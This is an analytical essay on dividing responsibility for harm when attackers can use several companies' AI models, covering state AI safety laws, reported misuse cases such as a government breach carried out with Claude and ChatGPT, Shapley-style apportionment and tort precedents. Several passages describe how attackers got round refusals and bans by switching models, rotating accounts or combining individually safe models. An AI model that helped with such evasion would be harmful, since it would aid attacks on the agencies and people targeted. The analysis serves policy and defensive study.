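New York's definition has almost the same wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, uses "materially contribute", the same loss figures and the same exclusion limited to sources other than foundation models. An earlier version was narrower, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Developers could have escaped that test more easily, because even a very dangerous model may have only a small chance of leading to a mass-casualty attack.

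The states differ mostly in procedure. New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks and to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date, so enforcement could not clarify the definition before then.

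The outcome under Illinois's SB 315 would depend on the same two phrases. If the bill's test is whether a model materially contributes to harm, and it excludes only information from sources other than foundation models, a second developer is in the same position as in California. If it excludes information from any public source, the developer could cite a competitor's model as such a source.

### A second developer with the same dangerous help

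Suppose model A is on the market and gives expert-level help with a known biological weapon, and this help enables 12 units of harm a year. A second company plans to release model B, which gives the same help. The company has signed the EU Code and is large enough to have the full duties under California and New York law. Attackers can switch freely between the models, so releasing B would add no harm and its last-in contribution is 0.

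| Rule | Can B's developer rely on A? | What B's developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, acceptable risk | Unclear, but probably not | Show that B's own risks are acceptable, or add safeguards first |
| EU Code, similarly safe models | Only if A qualifies as a safe reference model | Assess B and report to the AI Office, with less outside scrutiny |
| EU Code, security | Only if A is open and B is less capable | Protect B's weights unless B is exempt |
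| California and New York | No | Publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its risk assessment of B |

The two state laws treat B's risk as seriously as A's, but they don't prohibit B's release or prescribe its safeguards. They require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets capability thresholds and applies safeguards, and to follow it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's law for not requiring developers to mitigate catastrophic risk. That is largely right, although a developer must provide any particular safeguards its framework promises.

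Competitors' models can therefore still affect a developer's safeguards. If B's developer has a clause like OpenAI's in its framework, it could cite A's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken B's and still comply with that framework. The developer's own policy determines how it responds to the risks that the law's baseline requires it to assess.

The outcome also depends on the company's revenue and the model's training compute. If the second company had revenue below $500 million, it would not need a framework or a published risk assessment, though it would still have to publish basic information about B and report serious incidents. If it had trained B with less than 10^26 operations, California's duties for frontier models would not apply to B, even though B was as dangerous as A. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models, and models behind the frontier, might one day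 pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. B's developer could break this rule by announcing that B posed no catastrophic risk because A was already available, since under the definition one foundation model's availability doesn't remove the risk from another. The developer could safely publish that B poses a catastrophic risk and that releasing it adds little to the harm A already enables.

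## Misuse cases in which attackers used more than one company's model

A developer that says its model adds little to those already available is predicting what attackers would do without it. Several cases reported since 2025 offer some evidence about this. In these cases, attackers used models from two or more companies, sometimes replacing one with another and sometimes using each for a different task.

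### The breach of Mexican government agencies

In February 2026, the Israeli cybersecurity start-up Gambit Security reported that an unknown attacker had used Anthropic's Claude to break into Mexican government networks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026), Gambit said the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records, civil registry files and government employees' credentials. Gambit named the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility as victims. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* later reported that the attack hit nine agencies over two and a half months.

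Some of these bodies deny they were breached. The tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, the electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco said the attack affected only federal networks. Monterrey's utility detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but that period includes only the first weeks of the campaign. *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that Gambit's evidence includes the attacker's conversations with Claude, which Gambit found exposed online. These conversations are good evidence of what the attacker asked for and what Claude did, but the size of the theft is Gambit's estimate.

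Claude's role is fairly clear. It looked for weaknesses in the networks, wrote programs to exploit them, and ran thousands of commands on government computers. Reports differ more about ChatGPT. SlashGear's *How Hackers Used A Popular AI To Steal A Mountain Of Government* says the attackers turned to it when Claude fell short, which would make it a substitute. In Live Science's account, the two models are closer to complements, because Claude did most of the hands-on work and an OpenAI model wrote reports on the stolen data, which then went back to Claude.

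Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. It told the Los Angeles Times that Claude had refused some requests during the campaign, and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, included probes that could disrupt misuse. OpenAI also identified and banned accounts, according to Financial Radars' *AI-Assisted Hackers Blamed for Massive Security Breach* (2026).

### Dividing the breach between two developers

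The table divides 100 units of harm that the two models enabled together, under different assumptions about what each model could have done alone. The numbers are hypothetical, and we assume for now that no other model could have helped.

| Assumption | Harm with Claude alone | Harm with ChatGPT alone | Last-in contributions (Claude, ChatGPT) | Shapley shares (Claude, ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
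| Either model would have sufficed | 100 | 100 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| The attack needed both | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 | 50, 50 |
| Claude did most, and the two jobs were independent | 90 | 10 | 90, 10 | 90, 10 |
| Claude did most, and ChatGPT's job depended on it | 90 | 0 | 100, 10 | 95, 5 |
| Claude did most, but ChatGPT could have done more | 90 | 60 | 40, 10 | 65, 35 |

The Shapley shares are the same in the first two rows, but the effect of safeguards is different. Perfect safeguards at one company would have stopped the attack if it needed both models, but not if either model would have sufficed. An investigator who can't tell which was true can still report shares of 50 and 50, but neither company can use those shares to determine whether stronger safeguards would have stopped the attack.

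In all of the last three rows, Claude did most of the work and ChatGPT a little. The rows differ in what would have happened with only one of the models, and both rules depend on that as well as on what did happen. Live Science's account fits the fourth row best, since a model can't report on stolen data until someone steals it. SlashGear's account fits the fifth, because an attacker who turned to ChatGPT when Claude fell short might have relied on it much more if Claude had been unavailable. Claude's last-in contribution is 100 in the fourth row and 40 in the fifth.

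ChatGPT's last-in contribution stays at 10 in all three rows because it depends only on what the attacker could have done with Claude. Its Shapley share ranges from 5 to 35 because it also depends on what the attacker could have done with ChatGPT but without Claude. The attacker's logs are unlikely to show that, so in this case the minor contributor's last-in figure is easier to estimate than its Shapley share.

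### Models that the attacker never used

In three reported campaigns, attackers used Claude alongside a different company's model each time, and they probably had more than two models to choose from. Amazon's researchers found that a small group had broken into more than 600 firewall devices across dozens of countries. SlashGear attributes this to a Russian-speaking attacker with little technical skill who combined Claude with a model from DeepSeek. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a novice breached 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* describes a gang that used Claude and Grok to steal passwords and other details from over 400 Latin American institutions.

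Suppose a third company's model could have fully replaced Claude in the Mexican breach, with ChatGPT again reporting on whatever the attacker stole. Claude's last-in contribution then falls from 100 to 0, while ChatGPT's stays at 10. The Shapley shares become 46.67 for Claude, 46.67 for the third model and 6.67 for ChatGPT.

So the third company is assigned nearly half the harm from a breach in which nobody used its model. This is reasonable in a forecast, because the next attacker might well choose that model, but it is much harder to defend as a division of blame for an attack that has already happened. An investigator could count only the models that the attacker used, but Claude's share would then return to 95. Anthropic's figure would roughly double because the investigator counted fewer companies, even though Claude did the same thing in both cases.

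### Attackers who give models different jobs

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company was increasingly catching people who appeared to use several models. In one case, a covert influence operation, probably from Russia, had used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, apparently for use in other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

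Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar case in Bangladesh. One person used Claude to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. Claude doesn't generate images, so Anthropic thinks the person probably used the prompts with another company's model.

A text model and an image model are complements in such an operation, but the operator could have chosen among several of each. If the operation needed one of each kind, and either of two text models and either of two image models would have worked equally well, then each of the four has a last-in contribution of 0, even though removing both text models would have stopped the operation.

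Attackers can also use a second model to check the first. Anthropic found that a French-speaking hacktivist, who broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, had set up AI agents whose tasks included vetting findings from different models. This can increase harm even if the second model is no more capable than the first, as long as the two make different mistakes.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that combinations of individually safe models can enable more misuse than any of them alone. The study used models from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller now, but a company that tests only its own model would miss it.

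### What attackers do after a refusal or a ban

OpenAI gives one example of an actor linked to misuse of two companies' models. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation that it called "A2Z", and in 2025 Anthropic exposed another operation linked to the same actor. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) says this link suggests that the actor was using both companies' tools. The order in which the companies caught the actor doesn't show when it started using each model, so it doesn't establish that the actor switched to Claude because OpenAI had banned it.

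Other attackers return to the company that banned them. After OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform, Anthropic found an operation mass-producing political posts in Kenya. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Banning an account therefore has a much smaller effect than removing a model, so an estimate of Claude's last-in contribution doesn't measure the harm that Anthropic's bans prevent.

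The Kenyan case also suggests why tips between companies are valuable. When an operator can switch to another company's model, one company's ban prevents more harm if the other company bans the operator too. Suppose a campaign does 1 unit of harm a month and would take two months to rebuild with another company's model. If one company bans the operator, it prevents 2 of the year's 12 units. If a tip leads the only other company with a suitable model to ban the operator at the same time, and the operator can't get back in, the two bans prevent all 12.

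OpenAI's February 2026 report contains the best evidence of an attacker continuing without a particular model. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead.

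ChatGPT's last-in contribution to planning this campaign seems to have been close to 0. What replaced it is less clear. The user claimed that teams in their province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The user had also given ChatGPT a six-part outline at the start and described a force of 300 operators in that province, so ordinary staff may have finished the plan without any AI. If so, the campaign didn't need another model, and the case doesn't show that one was an adequate substitute for ChatGPT.

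The total harm to divide among the models was also small. The posts that OpenAI found had almost no audience, and the most popular meme on one site had 108 views. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI notes that some AI-generated posts had tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch had almost none, and that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI. An analyst who measured harm by counting generated posts would therefore attribute far too much of it to the models.

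Some attackers don't regard models as interchangeable. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Someone who thought any model would do probably wouldn't have tried so hard to reach that one. But the same person stole one AI vendor's access keys for several providers' models, which would make it easy to switch between them.

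The cases in Anthropic's report also conflict with the assumption that attackers always use the strongest model. They involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, except in one case of distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Strong safeguards on the most capable models may have pushed attackers towards weaker ones, though Anthropic can count only the misuse it detected.

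### What the companies measure and what they can see

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their models' contributions to these attacks differently. Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm done with AI compared with no AI, and considers the speed, scale and depth of an operation. OpenAI said in its October 2025 report that ChatGPT gave a Russian-speaking malware developer no capabilities beyond those available from "multiple publicly available resources". Those resources could include other companies' models, which Anthropic's baseline excludes, so one company could report a large uplift and the other none for the same attack.

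OpenAI's wording also concerns new capabilities, so it can leave out harm from attackers doing familiar things faster. In another case in the same report, OpenAI says the attackers mainly sought small gains in efficiency.

Each company sees only what happens on its own platform. In a June 2025 report, OpenAI called itself only one part of the AI world and welcomed threat reports from Google and Anthropic that added information. Anthropic says it can no longer see an influence operation once the operation is live. If the user behind the campaign against Takaichi had not come back, OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign had continued, and the refusal would have appeared to work.

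The companies also choose which cases to study and publish. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found them through its own automated safeguards and investigations, and it included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but that figure covers every kind of network, including those that used only ChatGPT. Neither number can be used to estimate how many attackers use several companies' models.

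Two companies that cooperate perfectly could still badly underestimate how many attackers use both of their models. Suppose that of every 100 attackers, 40 use both companies' models and 60 use only one. Each company independently catches 30% of the attackers on its platform. Together they catch about 38 attackers, but only about 4 of those are caught by both companies. If they relied on matching their lists of banned users, they would conclude that about 9% of attackers used both models, when the true figure is 40%.

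Published cases could also overstate how often attackers combine different companies' models. Anthropic chose its September 2026 cases because they were notable and new, and attacks that use several companies' models may be more likely to qualify. Attackers also sometimes mention a competitor's model in their requests, which lets a company discover the second model without comparing lists. Open-weight models are harder to account for, because an attacker who moves from ChatGPT to a copy of Qwen on a private machine no longer appears in OpenAI's records and may not appear in any other company's.

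## How courts treat harm that any one of several parties could have caused

Someone harmed in an attack like these might sue the company whose model the attacker used. The company could reply that the attacker would have done just as much harm with another company's model. Courts have heard similar arguments for more than a century, mostly from railways, manufacturers and employers, and have often rejected them.

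### Would the harm have happened anyway?

In most negligence cases, the claimant must prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court described it as a basic principle of tort, the branch of law under which people claim compensation for wrongs.

Like the last-in marginal contribution, the test compares the harm that happened with the harm that would have happened without one party. If models A, B and C would each have been enough to cause the 12 units of harm, each developer can show that the harm would have happened without its model, so the test clears all three. In the textbook example, two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation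 Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, argue that clearing both people violates common sense and principles of justice.

The test compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. If a developer wrongly left out a safeguard, the court asks whether that safeguard would have prevented the harm. An attacker's ability to switch models therefore matters even when nobody claims the developer should have withdrawn its model.

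Liability is also all or nothing, because the claimant has to show only that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose 100 attackers each do 1 unit of harm with model A, and each would have had a 60% chance of succeeding with a rival model if A had refused. Better safeguards on A would have prevented 40 units on average, but no single victim can show that the safeguards would probably have prevented their harm, so A's developer pays nothing. If the chance of succeeding with the rival model were 40%, the developer would pay for all 100 units, although better safeguards would have prevented only 60 on average. The UK Supreme Court acknowledges that the test makes some defendants pay for harm they did not cause and lets others avoid paying for harm they did cause.

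### Fires that merge

Jacob Anderson claimed that sparks from a railway engine had started a fire in a Minnesota bog in August 1918. The fire smouldered beside his land until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property. Shortly afterwards, one of the great fires that crossed the region that day reached his land. The railway argued that it owed nothing if other fires, for which nobody was responsible, would have done the same damage.

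In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co.* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld a verdict of $2,162.83. The trial judge had asked the jury whether the railway's fire was a "material or substantial" factor in the damage. The court added that if fires from two railways merge, each railway is liable for the whole loss, even if either fire alone would have been enough to cause it. This is *joint and several liability*, under which the victim can collect the full amount from any one defendant.

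The decision is a limited precedent because the court doubted that the evidence raised the question of a second sufficient fire, and because a state law already made railways liable for fires from their engines without proof of negligence. But the court thought earlier cases led to the same result without that law.

A Wisconsin court had decided the other way in *Cook* in 1898. According to *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co*, a later case about similar fires, the railway in *Cook* escaped liability because nobody could identify the origin of the other fire. The Minnesota judges pointed out the odd result that a railway would pay if the other fire came from a second railway, but not if its origin was unknown. The AI equivalent of a fire of unknown origin might be an anonymously published open-weight model. Under the *Cook* rule, such a release could protect every developer whose model gave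 an attacker the same help.

The "substantial factor" test leaves a great deal to the jury. The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and John Mackie, developed a more exact test, the *NESS test* (necessary element of a sufficient set). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and together were enough to produce the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The first fire and the dry house in its path form such a set, because the dry house alone would not have been enough. The same is true of the second fire, so both fires are causes.

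The test also handles cases in which no one person's conduct was necessary or sufficient. In an example that Ferey and Dehez take from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, Able, Baker and Charlie each lean on Paul's parked car at a mountain lookout, and it rolls over the edge. Any two would have been enough to move it. Able and Baker form a sufficient set, and Able is necessary to that set, so Able is a cause. The same reasoning applies to Baker and Charlie. However, the test doesn't measure how much each person contributed, so it can't determine how much each should pay.

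### One shot and two guns

Both fires reached Anderson's neighbourhood, but in other cases only one party did the damage and nobody can tell which. In November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions. Both fired in his direction from 75 yards away with the same kind of shot, and a single pellet from one of their guns hit his eye.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward Summers, and he couldn't prove whose shot injured him. The Supreme Court of California held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that his shot wasn't responsible. Otherwise, both could have avoided liability by blaming each other, leaving Summers with no compensation. The court thought it fairer to put the burden of proof on two careless men than on the person they had endangered. As a result, one hunter was probably held fully liable for an injury that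 only the other caused.

Shifting the burden of proof is harder to justify when any of 200 parties could have caused the harm. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years she couldn't identify the one that had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California declined to apply *Summers* unchanged because the responsible company might not be among those she had sued.

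The court instead created *market-share liability*, by four votes to three. If a claimant sues companies that together made a substantial share of the drug, each pays in proportion to its sales unless it proves it couldn't have made the pills that caused the harm. One company had already left the case by showing it began making DES only after Sindell's birth. Over many lawsuits, the total each company pays should roughly match the harm its own pills did, even though in most cases it pays for harm done by another company's pills. The dissenting judges objected that a company could now owe damages to a person it almost certainly hadn't harmed.

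English courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. Many victims had worked for several employers who negligently exposed them to asbestos dust, and doctors couldn't tell whose dust had caused the disease. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, allowed such victims to sue any of those employers for materially increasing the risk.

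*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002) left open whether each employer that had exposed a worker to asbestos owed the full damages. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords decided that an employer should pay only for its share of the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if the employer's wrong was to create a risk, the risk was the damage, and risks can be divided even when a disease can't. He compared it to a raffle, in which someone who buys a whole book of tickets has a larger chance than someone who buys one. Courts could divide the risk by length of exposure, adjusted for its intensity and the type of asbestos.

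The decision was costly for victims whose employers had gone out of business. Two insolvent companies accounted for 83.22% of the time that one victim, Mr Patterson, was exposed to asbestos, so on a claim of £100,000 his family could have collected only £16,780 from the other two. Within months, Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma through section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006. In *Sienkiewicz*, the employer was liable for full damages even though it had added only 18% to the victim's environmental exposure to asbestos, or about 15% of her total exposure.

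### Dividing the bill among the defendants

When one defendant pays the victim in full, it may ask the others to contribute. Ferey and Dehez suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark for how much each should bear. They emphasise that a person can contribute to harm without being necessary for it. Under this benchmark, two people whose merging fires do 100 units of damage would each bear 50, and the three people who push Paul's car over the edge would each bear a third of its value.

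Their approach works slightly differently when one wrong follows another. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) considers a surgeon who worsens an injury that somebody else caused. To put hypothetical numbers on this case, suppose a careless driver does 60 units of harm to a pedestrian, and a careless surgeon then adds 40. The surgeon alone would have caused no harm, because there would have been no patient, so the first 60 units go to the driver. The other 40 required both wrongs, so the Shapley value splits them equally, and the driver pays for 80 units and the surgeon for 20.

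But the surgeon may have behaved much worse than the driver. A *weighted* Shapley value divides the shared part in proportion to fault. If the surgeon's fault was three times as serious as the driver's, the surgeon pays 30 of the 40 shared units and the driver pays 10. The surgeon then pays 30 in total and the driver pays 70. Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches the two steps in the Restatement, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

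Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call a judgment acceptable if no group of defendants can object to it. Suppose defendants can validly object to paying more than the harm they could have prevented by behaving properly. In the surgeon's case, the surgeon could then object to paying more than 40, and the driver to paying more than 100. It would therefore be acceptable for the driver to pay 80 and the surgeon 20, or for the driver to pay 70 and the surgeon 30.

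Substitute models don't fit this standard. The developers of A, B and C could each object to paying anything, since none could have prevented any harm alone, so no division of the 12 units would satisfy all three. The Shapley value gives each of them 4, but its defenders have to rely on the axioms because they can't claim that nobody has grounds to object. Developers whose models are complements are closer to the driver and surgeon, since each made the other's contribution possible.

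*Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) extends the method to companies that owe compensation for fixing prices together. Like AI developers, these companies compete in one market, but they agreed to cause the harm, while developers of substitute models usually have no agreement with each other.

Equal division is easier to defend for merging fires than for hunters. In a preface to Ferey and Dehez's work, the economist Bruno Deffains points out that if one of two defendants caused 100 units of harm and each pays 50, the judge has made two mistakes: the guilty defendant pays 50 too little and the innocent one pays 50 too much. With merging fires, the judge doesn't have to work out which fire caused the damage, because both did.

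### Moral responsibility

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither makes the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, but Parfit argues that each acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. In the 12-unit case, that group is the developers of A, B and C.

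This closely matches the ordinary view of the two killers. It is less helpful to a developer deciding what to do while its competitors carry on. Withdrawing A alone would lose the good it does and protect nobody, so if releasing A is wrong, its developer seems to be required to make the world worse. A defender of Parfit could reply that the developers should agree to stop together, but that doesn't settle what one of them should do when the others refuse.

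In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern measure responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1. They count the fewest other changes needed before the result depends on a particular cause. If that number is k, the cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). Model A makes a difference only if B and C are both removed, so k is 2 and A's responsibility is 1/3. In general, each of n sufficient causes gets 1/n. The degrees don't always sum to 1. Each of the three people leaning on Paul's car gets 1/2, because removing one of the others would make that person necessary, so their degrees sum to 1.5.

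Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that marksman is fully responsible for the death and the others aren't responsible at all. But if none of them knew who had the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This distinction is useful for AI because an investigation may show that an attacker used model A, even though its developer could not have known in advance that the attacker would choose it over B or C.

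The main difficulty is that each party's responsibility shrinks as more parties do the same thing. If a hundred companies release equally dangerous models, each has a responsibility of 1/100, although each has done exactly what would make a lone developer fully responsible. The Shapley share shrinks in the same way, but this makes more sense there because the shares of a bill have to add up to the total, while measures of how badly each party behaved do not.

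### Applying the cases to model developers

In the old cases, courts distinguished situations that are easy to confuse when the causes are AI models. The table assumes that the developers of models A and B were both negligent.

| What the attacker did | Similar case | Strict but-for test | Likely result under the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used A and B together, when either would have been enough | Two fires merge | Clears both developers | Both are liable |
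| Used either A or B, but nobody can tell which | Two hunters fire | Victim can't prove a case against either | Both are liable, in full or by share |
| Used only A, when B would have served | A house burns down before a second fire arrives | Clears A's developer | A's developer alone is liable |

The claim that "another model would have done it" usually belongs in the last row. Lawyers call this *preemption* because one cause does the damage before another can. A's help was part of a set of events that actually led to the harm. B gave no help, so it isn't a cause under the NESS test, and a court would probably leave it out when dividing the damages.

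Even then, the defence may help. When a court values a house destroyed by one fire, it may take into account that a second fire was approaching, since a house about to burn is worth very little. A developer could similarly argue that the victim was about to lose the same data to an attacker using B. It would need evidence that such an attack was imminent, and the existence of another model wouldn't be enough.

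Every misuse case also involves a criminal, whose act comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's injury. In *Anderson*, the railway blamed an extraordinary wind that reached 76 miles an hour, relying on the rule that a new cause can release a wrongdoer who didn't control it and couldn't reasonably have anticipated it. The court replied that strong winds are not uncommon in Minnesota. AI developers publish lists of the attacks they expect and reports on the attackers they catch, so they would find it hard to call such attacks unforeseeable.

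Courts can be reluctant to make a supplier pay for a crime that a customer chose to commit. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to hold American gun makers liable for cartel violence. It relied on a federal law that protects gun makers, and found that Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that the companies had aided illegal sales. That law doesn't cover AI developers, but they could similarly argue that selling a product to the public is different from helping a particular criminal.

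When nobody knows which model an attacker used, the English cases may be more useful than the American ones. The *Fairchild* exception applies only if the possible causes worked in the same way. An earlier claim failed because a baby's blindness might have been caused by a doctor's error or by any of four other medical conditions. Two chatbots that could have given an attacker the same instructions probably work in the same way, while a chatbot and a disloyal laboratory technician probably don't. Under *Barker*, the exception can apply even if some of the possible sources weren't negligent, so a careless developer could still owe its share if the attacker might have used a careful developer's model instead. These judgments concerned disease, though, and the judges repeatedly described the exception as narrow.

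Market share would be a poor measure of each developer's contribution to the risk. The court in *Sindell* could use sales because all the companies made DES from the same formula, so one pill was as dangerous as another. Suppose model A has 80% of both ordinary users and attackers, and model B has the other 20%. A's safeguards let 1% of attackers through and B's let 20% through. Of every 1,000 attackers, 8 get help from A and 40 from B. If damages were divided by market share, A's developer would pay 80% of them, although A helped with only about 17% of the successful attacks. The approach in *Barker* avoids this error by adjusting for the intensity and type of exposure, but a court applying it to AI would need reliable figures on how often each company's safeguards fail.

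### What each rule would encourage

Suppose models A, B and C cause 12 units of harm, attackers use all three equally, and their shares of the general market are 60%, 30% and 10%. The last column shows what victims can collect if C's developer is bankrupt.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims collect without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to 12 | Up to 12 | Up to 12 | 12 |
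| Market share | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Share of the risk | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Victims can't collect more than 12 in total under joint and several liability. The developers bear the risk that one of them can't pay, whereas the victims bear it under the two rules based on shares. The California Supreme Court confirmed in 1988 that a DES maker owes only the portion of damages that matches its market share, even if the victim can't collect the rest.

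The but-for test gives developers of interchangeable models no financial reason to be careful. In *Fairchild*, Lord Bingham warned of a similar loophole for employers, who could have escaped mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom earlier employers had exposed to too much asbestos. A developer could avoid liability in much the same way by waiting for a competitor to release an equally dangerous model first.

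Joint liability can correct this. Suppose effective safeguards would cost each developer 3 units, and a developer that adopts them owes nothing. If all three are careless and split the 12 units of harm equally, each pays 4, so each would rather adopt safeguards. Once one does, the other two owe 6 each and have an even stronger reason to follow. Together they spend 9 units to prevent 12 units of harm. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds more generally that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give the parties the right incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation.

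This works only if the law can reach every developer. If C is an open-weight model that its developer can't recall, A and B can spend 6 units on safeguards without preventing any harm, because attackers will use C. A and B would still adopt the safeguards to avoid liability. Victims might then collect nothing, since A and B were careful and C's developer may be abroad or bankrupt. Deffains has a related doubt about market-share liability. He regards it as a form of insurance that is far from guaranteeing the best level of prevention.

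### Recent suits and bills

In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. As in a misuse case, the victim wasn't the user. But here the model allegedly helped form the user's beliefs, whereas a weapons or hacking case would concern help with a plan the attacker already had. The model he used is also known. To argue that another chatbot would have had the same effect, OpenAI would have to show how months of conversations with that chatbot would have gone.

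Legislators have also proposed clearer routes to compensation. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers in US federal court. The EU has already adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability for a defective product by showing that a third party's act also contributed to the damage. That would help a victim answer a developer who blames the attacker. The victim must still prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not recover its own losses this way.

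It is unclear whether any court has ruled on the "another model would have done it" defence in a case against an AI developer. A developer that tried it would have to prove that a competitor's model was capable enough and poorly enough protected to have helped the same attacker. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish either fact about a closed model. The developer would also be admitting that its own model could do the damage.
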